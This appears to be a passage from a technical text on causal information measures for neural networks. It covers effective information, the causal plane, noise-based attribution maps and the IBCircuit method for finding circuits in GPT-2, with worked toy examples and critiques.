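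In the cows and camels problem, the ordinary bottleneck kept the background and dropped the animal's shape. Whether this method also solves that problem depends on Y. If Y is the label an annotator writes after looking at the picture, painting sand behind a cow would not change Y, so storing the background brings no gain. If Y is the species of the photographed animal, no change to the picture affects Y, so the gain is zero for every code.

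The method doesn't require the full causal graph, but its user must know enough of the graph to be confident that Z is a backdoor set. It also needs discrete variables with few values, and the largest experiment had only 16 possible inputs. The three-step iteration for the ordinary bottleneck doesn't apply, because it relies on mutual information being a Kullback–Leibler divergence and the causal gain isn't one. Simoes and colleagues instead used gradient descent with occasional random jumps, and they expect larger problems to need better algorithms. If Y is a network's output and the experimenter draws the inputs uniformly, X and Y have no common cause and the new objective reduces to the ordinary bottleneck objective.

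### Setting a layer at random

Effective information uses the standard formula for mutual information but changes the distribution of the inputs. The idea comes from research on consciousness, where *An information integration theory of consciousness* replaces the outputs of one part of a system with independent noise and measures the mutual information between that noise and another part's response. Because the noise has no other connection to the response, any information they share comes from the first part's effect on the second. Erik Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) applies the measure to a whole system by setting the system to each of its n states with probability 1/n.

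For two successive layers T₁ and T₂ of a network,

EI = I(T₁;T₂) when someone sets every unit of T₁ independently and uniformly at random.

Like causal information gain, effective information uses the uncertainty that remains after each setting, but it subtracts this from the uncertainty under random settings instead of in ordinary use, so it can never be negative. For the switch and lamp, it is 0.311 bits.

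In the toy networks from the section on carrying information and doing work, units U1 and U2 both copied the relevant bit, and U3 copied an irrelevant one. The table gives the information about the output, in bits, first for ordinary inputs and then with all three units set at random to +1 or −1.

| Output | Whole layer, ordinary inputs | Whole layer, random settings | U1 | U2 | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
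| Copies U1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies U2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sign of U1 + U2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

The last three columns separate networks that looked identical in every observational measure. The third row also shows a drawback of random settings. Half of them make U1 and U2 disagree, which leads to a coin toss, although the two units never disagree on a real input.

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, applied this measure to networks during training. One network classified iris flowers from four measurements, and another classified the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. Both had hidden layers of only five or six units, because the calculation needs about ten million random settings. Effective information changed most when the training error was falling fastest.

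They split the measure into two parts. Sensitivity is the sum of what each connection would transmit if it were the only one, and degeneracy is what the layer loses because connections overlap:

EI = sensitivity − degeneracy.

In the last toy network, U1 and U2 would each transmit 1 bit alone, so the sensitivity is 2 bits and the degeneracy is 1.5 bits. Marrow and colleagues plot the two quantities against each other in what they call the causal plane. In many runs, the hidden and output layers first gained sensitivity and later degeneracy. Layers moved further across this plane in the digit network than in the iris network. Several redundant hidden layers added to the digit network hardly moved.

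The path resembles the fitting and compression phases of the information plane, but the axes have different meanings. A layer's position in the information plane depends on the data and the labels, while its position in the causal plane depends only on the weights and the analyst's settings. The causal plane therefore shows how much a layer can transmit, but not whether that information is relevant. A layer that passed on only background noise could score as highly as one that passed on the shape of the digit.

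Marrow and colleagues regard independence from the data as an advantage, because a network that generalises must handle inputs nobody has chosen yet. Their results give this argument little support, because effective information stayed roughly flat once the networks began to overfit, even as performance on training and test data diverged. They also ran each condition only three times.

The number of bins also affects this measure. If a connection passes on a uniformly random value unchanged, doubling the number of bins adds 1 bit. The estimates also become less reliable as layers widen. In the preprint by Marrow and colleagues, the full measure levelled off within ten million samples for layers of up to six units, with eight bins per unit. The digit network's first layer receives 25 inputs, which would have about 4 × 10²² possible combinations with eight bins each.

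### Which settings, and how often

The most persistent objection to effective information concerns its uniform distribution over interventions. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) points out that measures of causal strength need some such distribution, and describes three options: weighting states by how often they actually occur, making all states equally likely, or trying only small changes around the current state.

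The amount of information can depend heavily on how often each value is set. In the original example, setting the pressure to high or low with equal probability gives 0.531 bits of information about the weather. In a climate where pressure is low on 10% of days, setting it to high or low at these natural frequencies gives 0.211 bits, although pressure affects the weather in the same way.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives the usual defence of a uniform distribution, that it is the most reasonable choice for someone who knows nothing about the inputs. But someone who studies a trained network usually does know something about them. Which distribution counts as uniform also depends on how the states are divided. Suppose a dial has two positions, "off" and "on", that completely determine whether a lamp is lit. The effective information is 1 bit. If the manufacturer splits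 "on" into two positions that do the same thing, the effective information falls to 0.918 bits.

The choice of distribution matters even more when researchers search for the description with the highest score, as *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) does for systems that change over time. It aims to find causal emergence, in which a coarse description of a system has stronger causal relations than a detailed one. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) acknowledges the criticism. It still recommends the uniform distribution, but its revised theory no longer needs it to detect emergence, and it cites results in which the coarse description keeps its advantage under other distributions. This supports comparisons between descriptions of the same system, but the number of bits still depends on the distribution.

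No distribution suits every purpose, and the objection is correct on that point. Trying all settings equally often makes sense for finding out what a layer's wiring could transmit, but a study of how a network processes photographs should use the activity that photographs produce. The causal bottleneck has the same weakness, since its uniform p*(x) can give great weight to inputs that rarely occur.

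### Adding noise to find what matters

One can also intervene on the parts themselves and let an optimisation decide how strongly. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, do this to find out which regions of a picture a finished image network needs. They leave the weights alone and replace the activity r of each unit in one layer with

t = λr + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the unit's usual mean μ and standard deviation σ. At λ = 1 the unit works normally, and at λ = 0 later layers receive only noise. For each picture, a search looks for values of λ that let through as little information as possible while the network still gives the correct label.

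The penalty for each unit is the divergence of its noisy activity from pure noise:

−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² − 1] + λ²(r − μ)² / 2σ² nats.

The average number of bits is an upper bound on the information that gets through, as in the variational method. With λ = 0.5, a unit at its mean is assigned 0.46 bits, and one two standard deviations away is assigned 1.18 bits. Adding up the bits for all units at each position gives a map of the picture in bits. In one picture of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree almost none.

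Schulz and colleagues compared the maps with those of ten other methods on two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One test measured the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fell inside a box people had drawn around the object. For ResNet-50 the share was 62.0%, against 46.8% for the best alternative, and for VGG-16 it was 59.3% against 44.1%. The test measures how well a map agrees with people about where the object is. But a network might recognise a locomotive by the tracks, as Schulz and colleagues note, and an accurate map would then score badly.

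A better test replaces tiles of the image with a constant value, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and measures the gap between the two accuracy curves. With small tiles, the noise method scored highest on VGG-16 (0.582 against 0.555). With larger tiles on ResNet-50, it scored slightly below the best alternative (0.571 against 0.577).

If a region scores zero, the network can classify the picture without it, but may still use it when the picture has no added noise. In a picture with two monkeys, for example, the search may erase one because the other is enough to classify the picture.

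### From image regions to circuits

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use the same kind of noise to find circuits in language models. With β on the term for the output, as elsewhere, the quantity to minimise is

J = (information that passes through the parts) + β D[output of the full model ‖ output of the noisy model].

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give every attention head, or every connection, its own λ.
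2. Run the model on examples of one task, with noise in all parts at once.
3. Adjust all the λ values together to lower J, and repeat.
4. Keep the parts with the highest λ as the circuit.

The information term comes from the formula above, with one λ per part. (The version in the paper's main text takes the logarithm of a negative number, but the formula for single parts in its appendix is sound.)

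Bian and colleagues tested the method on the smallest GPT-2 with two tasks. The first was the sentence task with Mary and John. In the second, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and has to continue with a number above 41. They compared the method with ACDC, which removes connections one by one and checks the effect, attribution patching, which estimates those effects from gradients, and a method that learns which parts to switch off.

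| Test | Result for the noise method |
|---|---|
| Recovering the heads in published circuits, sentence task | Better than all three alternatives |
| Recovering the heads in published circuits, year task | Worse than ACDC |
| Matching the model with few heads, year task | Worse than ACDC below about 70 heads |
| Separating the two names with many heads, sentence task | Worse than the alternatives above about 90 heads |
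| Matching the model with few connections, both tasks | Better than ACDC and attribution patching |

They suggest the year task is harder for their method because it has many correct answers. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the method's circuits, containing 1.3% to 3.1% of the 2.2 million connections, separated the two names better than circuits from attribution patching did.

Compression itself contributed only modestly on the sentence task. Dropping the information term made recovery of published circuits slightly worse, while dropping the output term made it much worse. On the year task, replacing the information term with a simpler penalty clearly worsened the results, except in circuits of fewer than about 20 heads. Agreement with published circuits is also weak evidence, since experiments by Méloux and colleagues suggest that many circuits may explain the same behaviour.

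The search does not require anyone to design a contrasting input for each task, which Bian and colleagues stress as an advantage. But to score the finished circuits, they replaced all activity outside them with activity from contrasting inputs, such as sentences with other names.

### Whether learned noise is an intervention

The method's noise meets Woodward's requirements for an intervention: it comes from outside the network, has no connection with the input, and reaches the output only through the part that receives it. The conference abstract by Bian and colleagues is therefore misleading when it contrasts the method with "traditional causal interventions". Whereas do(T=t) cuts off the influence of the part's usual causes, the noise only weakens it while λ is above zero, which causal researchers call a soft intervention. The optimisation only determines which interventions to try.

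The number of bits measures how much information the experimenter allowed through, but the evidence about causes comes from whether the output stayed the same.

Adding noise to all parts together can reveal dependence that ablating them one at a time misses. In the toy network whose output is the sign of U1 + U2, setting either unit to zero had no effect. Replacing one of them with Gaussian noise that has the unit's usual mean and spread lowers accuracy to 84%, and replacing both lowers it to 50%. Replacing U3 does not change accuracy. A search that must preserve the output will therefore keep U1 and U2 and replace U3 with noise. Because the search tests a whole set of parts at once, it shows that the parts it keeps are together enough to preserve the output, without trying thousands of combinations.

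The search doesn't show that the parts it discards are unused. If a part has a backup that can fully replace it, the search may keep either one, and another run may keep the other. The search also doesn't show what a part computes. A high λ for an attention head means that the head's activity matters for the task, but researchers still need to test a hypothesis with an interchange intervention to find out whether the head holds a name or a position.

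The results also depend on the noise. Schulz and colleagues and Bian and colleagues both use independent Gaussian noise, which matches each unit's mean and spread but ignores how units vary together. Later layers may receive combinations of values that no input produces. Individual values can also be unrealistic. In the toy network, U1 is always +1 or −1, but the noise often gives it values near zero. Such noise is still an improvement on the noise that analysts assumed when they measured compression during training, because it passes through the network and anyone can check its effect on the output.
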